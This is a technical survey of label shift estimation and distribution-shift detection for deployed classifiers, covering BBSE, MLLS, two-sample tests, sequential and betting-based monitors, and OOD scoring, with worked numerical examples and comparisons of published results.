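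### How far off the estimate can be

The formula divides by the difference between recall and false-positive rate, so a weak classifier magnifies errors in the flag rate. With 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, an error of 0.03 in the flag rate becomes an error of about 0.04 in the prevalence. With 60% and 40%, the divisor is 0.2 and the error grows to 0.15. An error of 0.03 in the flag rate is not unusual for a batch of 1,000 cases, where it is about two standard errors. The weak classifier might then put a true prevalence of 30% anywhere from 15% to 45%. It would need 16 times as many cases to estimate prevalence as precisely as the strong classifier.

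The recall and false-positive rate are estimates too. The pneumonia classifier's recall of 60% was measured on only 100 patients with pneumonia, so the true figure could easily be 50% or 70%. Recalls in that range would put January's estimate between about 7% and 10%, rather than at 8.3%, before counting any error in the flag rate.

Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound. With n labelled source examples, m unlabelled new ones and k classes, the estimated weights ŵ satisfy, with high probability,

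‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of C, which is the smallest change in the answer frequencies that a change of size 1 in the weights can cause. If σ is small, some large change in the class proportions barely affects the answers, so the estimate amplifies the noise in the answer frequencies. σ is 0.088 for the strong detector and 0.028 for the weak one, which makes the weak detector's bound about ten times as large. Labelled and unlabelled data cannot replace each other, because a million new X-rays do not make up for a confusion matrix estimated from a few hundred old ones. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels in an image.

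Even a perfect classifier has a small σ if one class is rare, because σ cannot exceed the proportion of the rarest class. If 0.1% of the labelled X-rays show pneumonia, σ is at most 0.001. The theorem applies only when n is greater than 80 log(n)/σ², which here means more than a billion labelled X-rays. The rough calculation above shows that the method can give a usable answer with far fewer, so the theorem is more useful for understanding what makes the problem hard than for estimating how much data a hospital needs. It also supports Lipton and colleagues' advice to collect equal numbers of labelled examples from each class where possible.

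### Detecting a shift without measuring it

The equation μ = C w also gives a test for label shift. Lipton and colleagues show (Proposition 4) that, under the three assumptions, the class proportions have changed if and only if the proportions of the classifier's predictions have changed. If the prediction proportions are unchanged, a weight of 1 for every class solves the equation, and this is the only solution because C is invertible. Black-box shift detection (BBSD) therefore detects label shift by comparing only the classifier's predictions on old and new data. This is much easier than comparing the images themselves, because two-sample tests lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

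Proposition 5 drops the assumptions and proves a weaker result. If the joint distribution of inputs and labels is unchanged, then the distribution of inputs is unchanged, and so is the distribution of the classifier's answers. A real change in the distribution of answers therefore proves that the data have changed, which makes the test useful as a general alarm, especially when it compares the full softmax outputs. But the data can also change without changing the distribution of answers. For example, if prevalence rose from 10% to 15% while the detector's recall fell from 90% to 63%, it would still flag 18% of people.

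In 2018, Lipton and colleagues tested detection on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a small network trained for five passes over the data. They removed a fraction of the 5s from the classifier's training and validation data but not from the test set. When they removed none, the detection test gave false alarms at the expected rate. When they removed half, it detected the change more often than a leading kernel test that compared the images directly, and nearly as often as an idealized test with access to the true labels. Training the classifier for longer made the detection test more sensitive.

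To test estimation, the researchers drew new class proportions at random and compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, an older method that finds weights by matching average features of the images. BBSE's error fell faster as the amount of data grew. The running time of kernel mean matching grows with the cube of the number of examples, and the researchers could not run it on more than about 8,000. On CIFAR-10 they could compare BBSE only with an uncorrected classifier, and retraining with the estimated weights improved accuracy.

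These results show that the arithmetic works with image classifiers, which was less obvious in 2018 than it is now. They do not show how often label shift occurs, because the researchers created each shift by resampling images within their classes, which kept the appearance of each class the same.

### Correcting the classifier

Once the weights are available, the classifier itself can adapt. Lipton and colleagues retrain it to minimize

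Σ_i w(y_i) × loss(f(x_i), y_i)

so that every training example with the disease counts three times and every example without it counts 0.78 times. Their procedure uses half the labelled data to train the classifier and the other half to estimate C. If σ falls below a chosen threshold, it sets all the weights to 1 and makes no correction. Negative weights become zero. They can arise by chance, for example if the strong detector flags only 7% of a batch, which gives a prevalence of −4%. Training with a negative weight would reward the classifier for getting that class wrong, without limit.

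When nothing has shifted, correction only adds noise through the weights, so Lipton and colleagues propose correcting only after the test has detected a change. They also found that BBSE did worse than the baselines on very small datasets, because it uses half the data to measure the confusion matrix.

An alternative that avoids retraining applies Bayes' rule to the classifier's probabilities:

q(y|x) = w(y) p(y|x) / Σ_j w(j) p(j|x)

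A patient whom the detector gave a 25% chance of disease now has a chance of 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.58), or 56%, and moves from the "probably healthy" group to the "probably ill" group. This works only if the original 25% was accurate. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that retraining may also be problematic for networks with very many parameters, likely because such a network can fit every training example perfectly, which leaves the weights on those examples with little effect.

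### Better estimates from the same data

Several later methods address the noise that matrix inversion magnifies. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduces RLLS, which penalizes the distance between the weights and 1. The penalty pulls the estimate towards "no shift" when there is too little data to show otherwise. RLLS therefore understates some real shifts but gives fewer wild estimates. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it improved accuracy over earlier methods, most clearly when samples were small or shifts were large.

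Maximum likelihood label shift (MLLS) uses the classifier's predicted probabilities, while BBSE uses only its flags and so counts a patient with a 51% chance of disease the same as one with a 99% chance. MLLS estimates the new class proportions as those that make the new data most likely. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker introduced the usual procedure in 2002. It starts from the old proportions, corrects every patient's probabilities with the Bayes formula above, takes the average as the new proportions, and repeats.

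For example, suppose the strong detector outputs a probability of 50% for everyone it flags and 1.2% for everyone else, which are the correct figures on the source data. With 34% of patients flagged, the average probability is 17.8%. Correcting the probabilities for a prevalence of 17.8% and averaging again gives 24.0%. Repeating this step gives 27.4%, and the estimates converge to 30%. BBSE gives the same estimate because the two probabilities contain no more information than the flag.

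Real classifiers give finer probabilities, and with these Garg and colleagues measured a mean squared error two to ten times lower for MLLS than for BBSE, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage disappeared when they ran MLLS on coarse probabilities taken from the confusion matrix, so it comes from the extra detail in the probabilities and not from maximizing a likelihood.

The probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that among source cases with the same predicted probabilities, each class occurs at its predicted rate. Suppose the detector gives the people it flags an 80% probability of being ill, but only half of them are. The iteration then ends at 36% instead of 30%. On unchanged source data it ends at 18% instead of 10%, which falsely indicates a shift. Garg and colleagues prove that MLLS converges to the true proportions as data accumulate if the classifier is calibrated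 and its confusion matrix is invertible. More unlabelled data does not reduce the error from poor calibration.

Neural networks are usually overconfident, so their predicted probabilities need adjustment on held-out labelled data before MLLS can use them. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) rescales the network's scores and adds an offset for each class. With this adjustment, MLLS needed no retraining and beat both RLLS and retraining with BBSE's weights across a range of datasets and shifts. The paper also proves that the likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum.

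*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) relaxes the calibration requirement. The method accepts the classifier's most confident predictions as they are and counts the classes among them. It then goes through the remaining cases in order of confidence, corrects each prediction using the proportions counted so far, and adds the top class to the count. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method consistently beat the iterative procedure of 2002. The method requires almost all of the confident predictions to be correct, which is realistic for digits but much less so for a detector whose flags are wrong half the time.

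Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, treats both the confusion matrix and the new class proportions as unknown and computes a probability distribution over them. The result is a range of plausible values for each class instead of a single number. The method also links similar classes, so that a rare class such as "bus" can borrow information from "car". Kimura's comparison adds up the absolute errors in the estimated proportions over all classes, and for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, also gives the accuracy after correction:

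| Method | Error, MNIST | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSE | 0.038 | 0.112 | 1.62 | 69.0% |
| Iterative procedure of 2002 | 0.052 | 0.194 | 2.10 | 63.2% |
| RLLS | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.92 | 71.2% |
| MLLS | 0.010 | 0.052 | 0.71 | 73.4% |
| Kimura's method | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.22 | 78.3% |

The ordering fits the earlier papers, and the gaps widen with the number of classes, as expected when each class has fewer examples. The 2002 procedure's 2.10 on CIFAR-100 must be wrong, because the procedure always produces valid proportions and two sets of proportions can differ by at most 2 on this measure.

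The method in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) suits users who need a guarantee more than good average accuracy. It avoids inverting C by putting a confidence interval around every entry of C and every answer frequency, keeping all the weights compatible with those intervals, and reporting the lowest and highest weight for each class. In the detector example, if the intervals are 85% to 95% for recall, 8% to 12% for the false-positive rate and 31% to 37% for the flag rate, the prevalence lies between 23% and 38%.

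Such ranges matter when another calculation uses the weights. Li, Han and Ma build prediction sets, which are lists of candidate classes meant to contain the right one for a chosen share of inputs, such as 90%. With only 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples, sets that treated the estimated weights as exact contained the right class less than 90% of the time, even though the estimates were correct on average. Sets that allowed for the whole range of weights contained it more than 90% of the time in the benchmark experiments, but they were larger.

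### Proportions that keep moving

A hospital that wants a new estimate every day or week has to trade off noise against delay, a problem that Lipton and colleagues left for future work. With 100 patients a day, the strong detector's daily estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Pooling 30 days cuts that to about 1 point. But if prevalence climbed steadily from 10% to 30% over the month, the pooled estimate at the end would be about 20%, when the true figure was 30%.

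Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, accept noisy estimates and average out the errors through many small updates to the classifier. In each round they apply BBSE to a small unlabelled batch, use the result to estimate the classifier's current loss, and adjust the classifier slightly. They keep negative proportions because setting them to zero would make the estimates too high on average, and the method relies on errors cancelling over many rounds. Over T rounds, the method's total loss exceeds that of using the best classifier for each round by at most an amount proportional to V^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V is the total change in the class proportions. The average excess per round therefore shrinks over time if the proportions drift slowly enough. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) addresses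 the same problem using a time-varying probability distribution over the proportions, and adapts the classifier by reweighting its outputs.

### When the classes themselves look different

All these estimators assume that each class still looks the same, and they return an estimate even when it doesn't. For the strong detector, any flag rate between 10% and 90% gives a prevalence that looks valid. A false-positive rate that had risen to 28% would produce the same 34% flag rate even if prevalence had not changed. Correction would then make things worse by tripling the weight on people with the disease, so the detector would flag even more readily when it was already raising too many false alarms.

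Lipton and colleagues propose a check. Under label shift, the source data reweighted by the estimated weights should match the new data in every respect, and not only in the classifier's answers. Let φ(x) be a list of features of an input. The check computes

‖ (1/n) Σ_i ŵ(y_i) φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ_j φ(x′_j) ‖²

where the x_i are source inputs and the x′_j are new ones. A kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, makes it possible to compare a very large number of features without listing them. Suppose the average brightness of an X-ray was 0.6 for people with the disease and 0.4 for people without. At 30% prevalence the average should be 0.46, and if the new X-rays average 0.55, more than the class proportions has changed. Lipton and colleagues say that the distance should be about as large as sampling error alone would produce.

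The check needs features that contain more than the classifier's predictions. The weights are solved to make the reweighted proportions of predicted classes match those in the new data exactly, so a check on predictions alone would always pass. The check also compares only inputs, so it misses any concept drift that leaves their distribution unchanged.

González and colleagues measured what happens when the assumption fails, using Amazon reviews that they sorted into positive and negative. Under pure label shift, the corrections worked as intended. When the share of positive reviews differed by 50 percentage points between training and test data, counting the classifier's predictions gave an average error of 17 points, compared with 9 for the adjusted count and 2 or 3 for the 2002 procedure. The adjusted count's worst errors came from training sets with only 2% of one class, which made its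 estimate of recall or the false-positive rate very unreliable.

They then trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. Half the reviews were positive in both sets, so the correct estimate was 50% positive. The simple count was off by 11 points, the adjusted count by 15, and the 2002 procedure, which had performed best under label shift, by 20. Averaging the classifier's probabilities without any correction did best, with an error of 6.5 points.

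Another experiment changed the number of positive book reviews and kept everything else in proportion, which altered the mix of books and electronics in the positive class. All the correcting methods became less accurate, while the simple count became more accurate by chance. When positive reviews became rarer, the remaining ones were mostly about electronics, which the classifier missed more often, and these misses offset its tendency to overcount. González and colleagues conclude that correction can make estimates worse, and that no general method reliably identifies which kind of shift is present. They also note that this kind of shift would reduce to label shift if the classes were finer. For example, a hospital that suspects its pneumonia patients now include more children could treat child and adult pneumonia as separate classes, if it has labelled examples of both.

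Real data are likely to break the assumption to some degree. Li, Han and Ma used driving images from Singapore as source data and images from Boston as new data. Prediction sets that used the true class weights contained the right class less than 90% of the time, so the two sets of images must have differed in more than class proportions. Sets that used the full range of weights stayed above 90%, but only because the ranges were wide enough to compensate for part of the mismatch. The ranges narrow as the samples grow, so with more data they would compensate for less of it.

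*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) studies covariate shift and two broader conditions as alternatives to label shift, and these can lead to different estimates. If the flag rate is 34% because more people now resemble those the detector used to flag, and such people still have a 50% chance of being ill, the prevalence is 17.8% (the first average in the iteration above), not the 30% estimated under label shift. The flag rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a few labels could. About 79 of every 100 flagged patients would have the disease under label shift, compared with 50 under this covariate shift.

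## Testing a window of recent data for any shift

Estimates of new class proportions are only as reliable as the label shift assumption behind them. A team that doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can start more broadly, by testing whether the recent inputs, taken together, still look like the reference data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of doing this for images, and researchers still use its results as a baseline.

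The pipeline reduces each image to a few numbers, then runs a two-sample test to compare the numbers from the reference images with those from the window. The reduction leaves the test fewer dimensions to compare, since even a tiny colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values.

### Reducing an image to a few numbers

Some reductions do not use the classifier. Principal components analysis finds the directions along which the training images vary most and records where an image lies along each. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 directions, which preserved about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10. A sparse random projection uses 32 random mixtures of pixels. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. The researchers tried a trained autoencoder and an untrained one with random weights.

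The classifier itself reduces an image to ten softmax outputs or a single predicted class. BBSD uses these outputs to detect label shift, and Rabanser and colleagues wanted to know whether they also reveal other kinds of shift.

The last reduction is a domain classifier, a new network that learns to tell reference images from recent ones. It trains on half of each batch and then predicts which batch each image in the other half came from. If nothing has changed, it can do no better than chance.

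### Four two-sample tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of single numbers. Let F_p(z) be the share of reference values at or below z, and F_q(z) the same share in the window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

Suppose a digit classifier gives the digit 6 a probability below 0.01 for 90% of 10,000 reference images but only 75% of 100 recent ones, and no other threshold gives a larger gap. Then Z = 0.15, and the p-value is about 0.02.

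That looks like a shift, but the classifier has ten outputs, so the KS test runs ten times. With a cut-off of 0.05, ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so a shift now requires at least one p-value below 0.005. The result for the digit 6 no longer counts, because the gap must now be about 0.17 for a window of 100 images. The correction is cautious, but it keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% even when the outputs depend on one another.

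Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) looks at all the numbers for an image at once. It uses a kernel such as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones, and computes

MMD² = (average kernel within the reference data) + (average within the window) − 2 × (average between the two)

If both batches come from the same distribution, an image resembles images from the other batch as much, on average, as those from its own, and the result is close to zero. With average similarities of 0.50 and 0.52 within the two batches and 0.46 between them, the result is 0.10. A permutation test shuffles the images between the batches many times and recomputes the result after each shuffle. If 10 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.10 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

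For hard predictions, meaning the classifier's top answers, the chi-squared test compares the observed count O of each answer in each batch with the count E expected if both batches had the same proportions:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The disease detector described earlier flagged 18% of people at first and 34% later. In two batches of 100 people, that is 18 flagged and 82 unflagged in the first, and 34 flagged and 66 unflagged in the second. If the rate had not changed, the expected counts would be 26 flagged and 74 unflagged in each batch. The chi-squared statistic is 6.65, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.

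A binomial test checks whether the domain classifier beats chance. To pass, the classifier must classify at least 61 of 100 held-out images correctly, but with 10,000 images an accuracy of about 51% is enough.

MMD can detect some changes that separate KS tests cannot. If fever and a fast heart rate used to occur together and now occur independently, each as often as before, the distribution of each measurement is unchanged and only their relationship differs. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* that feature-by-feature tests miss such changes. However, MMD compares every pair of inputs, so the computation grows with the square of the batch size, and Rabanser and colleagues ran it on no more than 1,000 recent images. Pullu and colleagues used a faster approximation on a 137.5-million-row table from the online retailer Trendyol. It detected 80% of the stronger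 drifts they injected, with 3% false alarms. The column-by-column KS test raised an alarm every time, with or without drift, because some columns resembled identifiers and the reference and recent samples contained different ranges of them.

### How much data the tests needed

Rabanser and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and then altered the test images. They removed part of one class, added noise, rotated, moved and enlarged images, and made adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes designed to fool a classifier. The alterations usually came in versions affecting 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. Each test ran at a cut-off of 0.05 on five random splits of the data. The table gives the share of shifts detected, by the number of recent images:

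| Reduction | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | KS | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Trained autoencoder | KS | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Softmax outputs | KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Hard predictions | Chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |
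| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | – |
| Softmax outputs | MMD | 35% | 50% | – |

KS tests on the softmax outputs did best at every window size. Hard predictions from the same classifier did much worse because they leave out its confidence. If noise lowers the probability the classifier gives every 7 from 0.99 to 0.80, the classifier still reports the same number of 7s, so the chi-squared test cannot detect the change, but the KS test on the probabilities for 7 shows a large difference.

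KS tests also outperform MMD on the same softmax outputs, probably because the KS test depends only on the order of the values, so a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 can count as much as one from 0.1 to 0.9. MMD depends on distances, and the large distance between a confident prediction of 3 and a confident prediction of 7 likely makes such small changes hard to detect.

The domain classifier is weak in small windows because half the data goes to training it, leaving only the other half for the test. It also needs fresh training for every window, which is why *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses softmax outputs and MMD on features instead. However, the domain classifier can pick out the images most typical of the new data. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between MNIST's own training and test sets, which should have the same distribution.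 Many of the images the domain classifier picked out were 6s, which lean slightly to the right in the training set. A KS test on the pixels of the 6s gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected cut-off, though people barely notice the difference and it did not harm the classifier.

The overall rates depend on which shifts the researchers chose to simulate. With softmax outputs and 10,000 images, the tests always detected strong noise and the medium and large rotations and zooms. They detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time, not far above the false-alarm rate.

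Removing part of a class is pure label shift, which BBSD was designed to detect, yet its detection rate was only 7% with 100 images, 33% with 500 and 70% with 10,000. The KS formula accounts for these figures fairly well. The researchers removed 10%, 50% or 100% of the zeros, which normally make up a tenth of the images, so the share of zeros fell to about 9.1%, 5.3% or 0%. The largest gap in any output's distribution is then about 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. With 10,000 reference images and ten outputs, the corrected test needs a gap of about 0.17 in a window of 100, 0.08 in a window of 500 and 0.025 in a window of 10,000. It should therefore detect none of the removals with 100 images, only the complete removal with 500, and the 50% and 100% removals with 10,000.

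Pullu and colleagues wrote their own versions of the KS and MMD tests, and their detection rates differed from these figures by only 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They measured AUROC for whole windows instead of single images, and KS tests on softmax outputs scored 0.61 with 10 images, 0.87 with 50 and 0.99 with 500. The test is slow because it goes back to the reference data for every check. In a simulation with a million reference images, one check took 95 seconds.

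Their own method took less than a millisecond. It uses the reference data once, to set ten confidence thresholds and the minimum share of images that should pass each one. It raises an alarm when too few images in a window pass. Its AUROC was 0.78 with 10 images and 0.95 with 50, better than the KS test at both sizes. But the method reacts only to falling confidence, so it could miss a shift towards images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, such as the striped textures that fooled a ResNet-50 in Li and colleagues' experiments.

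### What the reduction hides

A test on the classifier's outputs cannot detect a change that leaves their distribution the same, however large the window. This can happen when a fall in recall offsets a rise in prevalence, as in the earlier example, or when the inputs change in a way that the classifier ignores.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct for any reduction, but they suspect that these are exceedingly unlikely unless someone is trying to cause them. Exact matches may well be rare, but a test can also miss a shift when the outputs are only similar. By the calculation above, a test on a window of 500 images will usually miss a gap of 0.05.

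Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) argue in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that inputs can be expected to change in ways the classifier ignores, because training discards information that may matter in the target data. This happened with the network that never learned to tell cats from dogs. Testing raw inputs avoids this loss and can detect more kinds of change, but it needs far more data to detect them reliably.

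### Testing again every day

Rabanser and colleagues ran each test once, on a batch already collected, and left streams of data for future work. A hospital would repeat the test for as long as it used the classifier. A daily test with a cut-off of 0.05 has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, and would give about 18 a year. Lowering the daily cut-off to 1/365 reduces that to about one a year. For ten softmax outputs and a window of 100 images, this raises the gap needed for an alarm from 0.17 to 0.21, so the test loses little sensitivity if the daily tests are independent.

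The population stability index (PSI), a monitor common in credit scoring, can give frequent false alarms when batches are small. It sorts a feature into bins and sums (a − b) log(a/b), where a and b are the shares of new and reference records in each bin. An index above 0.2 conventionally counts as a shift. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with no shift. PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on almost none with 250 or more. The threshold stays the same whatever the batch size, but with ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18 for each feature.

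KS and MMD tests gave false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 on average. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction cut false alarms substantially, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it, so the experiment provides no evidence of a reduction.

Many monitors use a sliding window, which drops the oldest input each time a new one arrives, and repeat the test at every step. Consecutive tests therefore share almost all their data. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that users cannot infer from ordinary p-values how often such a monitor will raise a false alarm. In their experiments, the true rate was orders of magnitude lower than the nominal one, which means that the monitor is much less sensitive than it could be at the nominal rate.

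The solution is to set the threshold for the whole stream instead of for a single test. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) do this in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* by simulating many unshifted streams from the reference data and choosing a separate threshold for each time step. This keeps the false-alarm rate constant over time.

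### When inputs are not independent

Every threshold so far is valid only if inputs arrive independently. Suppose a clinic takes four nearly identical X-rays of each patient. A window of 100 images then contains only 25 patients. A gap of 0.17 in one output would occur by chance 0.5% of the time if the images were independent, but here it occurs by chance about 40% of the time.

Raising the threshold for correlated data prevents the false alarms but hides real changes. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) found that, on measurements from network devices, a method that assumed independence needed an inflated threshold and then missed changes. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) found the same problem in monitors that have labels. Thresholds set on shuffled data gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of unaltered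 streams when the data kept their original order. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but also almost all the power to detect a real fault.

Ordinary variation can cause false alarms even without correlation. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a classifier of animal photographs whose reference data include both day and night. Every batch taken at night differs from that mixture, so a strict test raises an alarm each time. They recommend giving the test the context, such as the time of day, so that it responds only to differences that the context does not explain. Someone must list the harmless kinds of variation in advance.

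### How long a window

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) summarizes the usual advice that long windows are more accurate but can miss rapid changes, while short ones catch sudden changes but can miss gradual ones. The KS formula quantifies this trade-off. After a sudden shift, the gap grows in proportion to the share of new inputs in the sliding window. If the shift eventually produces a gap of 0.5, a window of 100 images reaches its detection threshold after about 35 new images and a window of 500 after about 80. If the eventual gap is only 0.10, the window of 500 needs about 400 new images, and the window of 100 will usually miss the shift however long it lasts.

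In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) measured the delay in detecting a shift for four models that judge whether a prompt to a chatbot is harmful. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attempts to get round a chatbot's rules. A KS test compared the model's last 100 or 200 scores with scores from the start of the stream. To set the threshold, Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the largest KS statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile.

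The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 streams (86.8%), where success meant an alarm after the shift began and none on a matching stream without a shift. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so the other 106 failed because the alarm came too early or the matching stream also set one off. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200.

These results are for large, sudden changes, because most of the new prompts were harmful and the earlier ones were not. Leong notes that the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy. Detecting paraphrased requests took about 28 prompts with one model and 86 with another, so a window that suits one classifier may not suit another.

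Between 2% and 10% of the 500-prompt streams without a shift set off a false alarm, depending on the model. A service that handles 10,000 prompts a day would process twenty such streams daily, so even the lowest rate would mean a false alarm every two or three days. For one model, Leong also tried a more realistic mixture of harmless prompts, including code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after recalibration on the mixture.

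A monitor can also avoid a fixed window by accumulating evidence. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method keeps a running total,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

where z_t is how far the latest score lies above its usual average, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Small excesses add up over time, and the total returns to zero when scores are normal. In Leong's simulation, the KS test with a window of 100 needed unusual prompts to make up 20% of the traffic before it caught four streams in five. CUSUM managed this at 4%, but took about 930 prompts. Its reliability on mixed harmless traffic is unclear, because the false-alarm rate was 100% in one run of the experiment and 6.6% in another.

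### Betting that something has changed

Another family of methods controls false alarms over an unlimited number of tests. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain it as a betting game. Each input gets a strangeness score, and its p-value is the share of reference scores at least as high. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on small p-values, so that each input multiplies the money by 1.5 − p. Without a shift, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Raising an alarm at 20 units therefore keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. If the inputs become strange enough that p is typically 0.1, the money grows by 40% each time and reaches 20 units after nine inputs.

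Detection takes nine inputs only if the shift is present from the start. Over a long period without a shift, the gambler usually loses money, because a gain and a loss of the same percentage multiply to a net loss. With this simple bet, 1,000 unshifted inputs would typically leave the gambler with so little money that detecting the same shift would then take over 140 inputs.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a version that avoids this by starting a new game at every input and adding up the money from all the games. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 1/α units. The guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually occur, but on average at least about 1/α inputs pass first. With the alarm set at 10,000 units, a hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a week could expect at least about ten weeks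 between false alarms.

Their guarantee still holds if the monitor changes what it measures as data arrive, provided that it places each bet before receiving the next input. In one set of restaurant reviews, mentions of the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. A monitor that used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the text found the right question and gave the fastest warning. Zhou and colleagues also tested monitors on notes that an AI system drafted for doctors before and after a known update. The update changed the structure of the whole note, and a monitor that compared general numerical summaries of the text was faster than the question-based one. Both outperformed monitors whose measure of change was fixed in advance.

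Betting tests are usually somewhat slower to detect a shift. *What Changed?* (2026) reports that a betting test raised no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect the shift. Leong at first found that a betting test detected weak shifts better than the KS test, but then traced the advantage to the reference data, because the betting test had used 500 reference scores and the KS test 100. When both used the same 500, the KS test was faster, taking 27.5 prompts on average against 35.7 for the betting test. Betting tests also assume that the order of the inputs carries no information, so a nightly change in the patients can trigger an alarm without any lasting shift.

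## Single-input scores and window tests compared

An OOD score and a window test often use the same numbers, the outputs or features of the classifier's last layers, but they test different hypotheses. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) state both in *Combine and Conquer*. For a single input, the null hypothesis is that the input, together with its predicted class, came from the source distribution P. For a window, it is that the whole batch came from P.

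An X-ray of a patient with a severely curved spine may be rare under P and still come from P, so that one image is not enough to tell whether P has changed. A window of inputs gives better evidence, because such cases should turn up at a steady rate if P has not changed, and an excess of them suggests that it has.

A flag on one input is a reason to have a person review that input before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. An alarm on a window is a reason to investigate the classifier and its incoming data, for example by checking the scanner or labelling a sample of recent cases. The alarm does not identify which inputs to reject, and Rabanser and colleagues state that their tests cannot decide whether any given image is out-of-distribution.

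Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that a flag on a single input can be ambiguous. A score computed from a network's features or outputs depends on both the input and the network, so a flag may mean that the input is unfamiliar or that the network handles a familiar input badly. Testing a window of inputs largely removes this ambiguity, because the distribution of a fixed classifier's scores changes only if the distribution of its inputs changes.

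The two methods also need different amounts of data. Once its threshold is set, a score gives a result for each new input immediately. A window test needs a full batch, so the classifier may already have misclassified many of those inputs by the time the test detects a shift.

### One outlier a day

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs a day, one of them a true outlier, and the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The score then flags about 50 familiar inputs a day, so even if it catches every outlier, only about one flag in 51 is correct. The best method on near images in the ImageNet comparison catches 40% of outliers. At that rate, the score gives about 250 false flags and two true ones every five days.

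A stricter threshold reduces false flags but misses more outliers. If the scores of familiar inputs and outliers are normally distributed with the same spread, accepting 99.9% of familiar inputs cuts false flags to one a day. The share of outliers caught then falls from 40% to less than 5%, or about one outlier every three weeks.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures how far a detector's precision can fall between validation data rich in targets and data where targets are rare. One detector's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, averaged 95.5% on two collections in which 82% and 100% of the items were targets. On a third collection, with 10.5% targets, it was 18.3%. Bayes' rule, applied to the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate, had predicted 17.7%.

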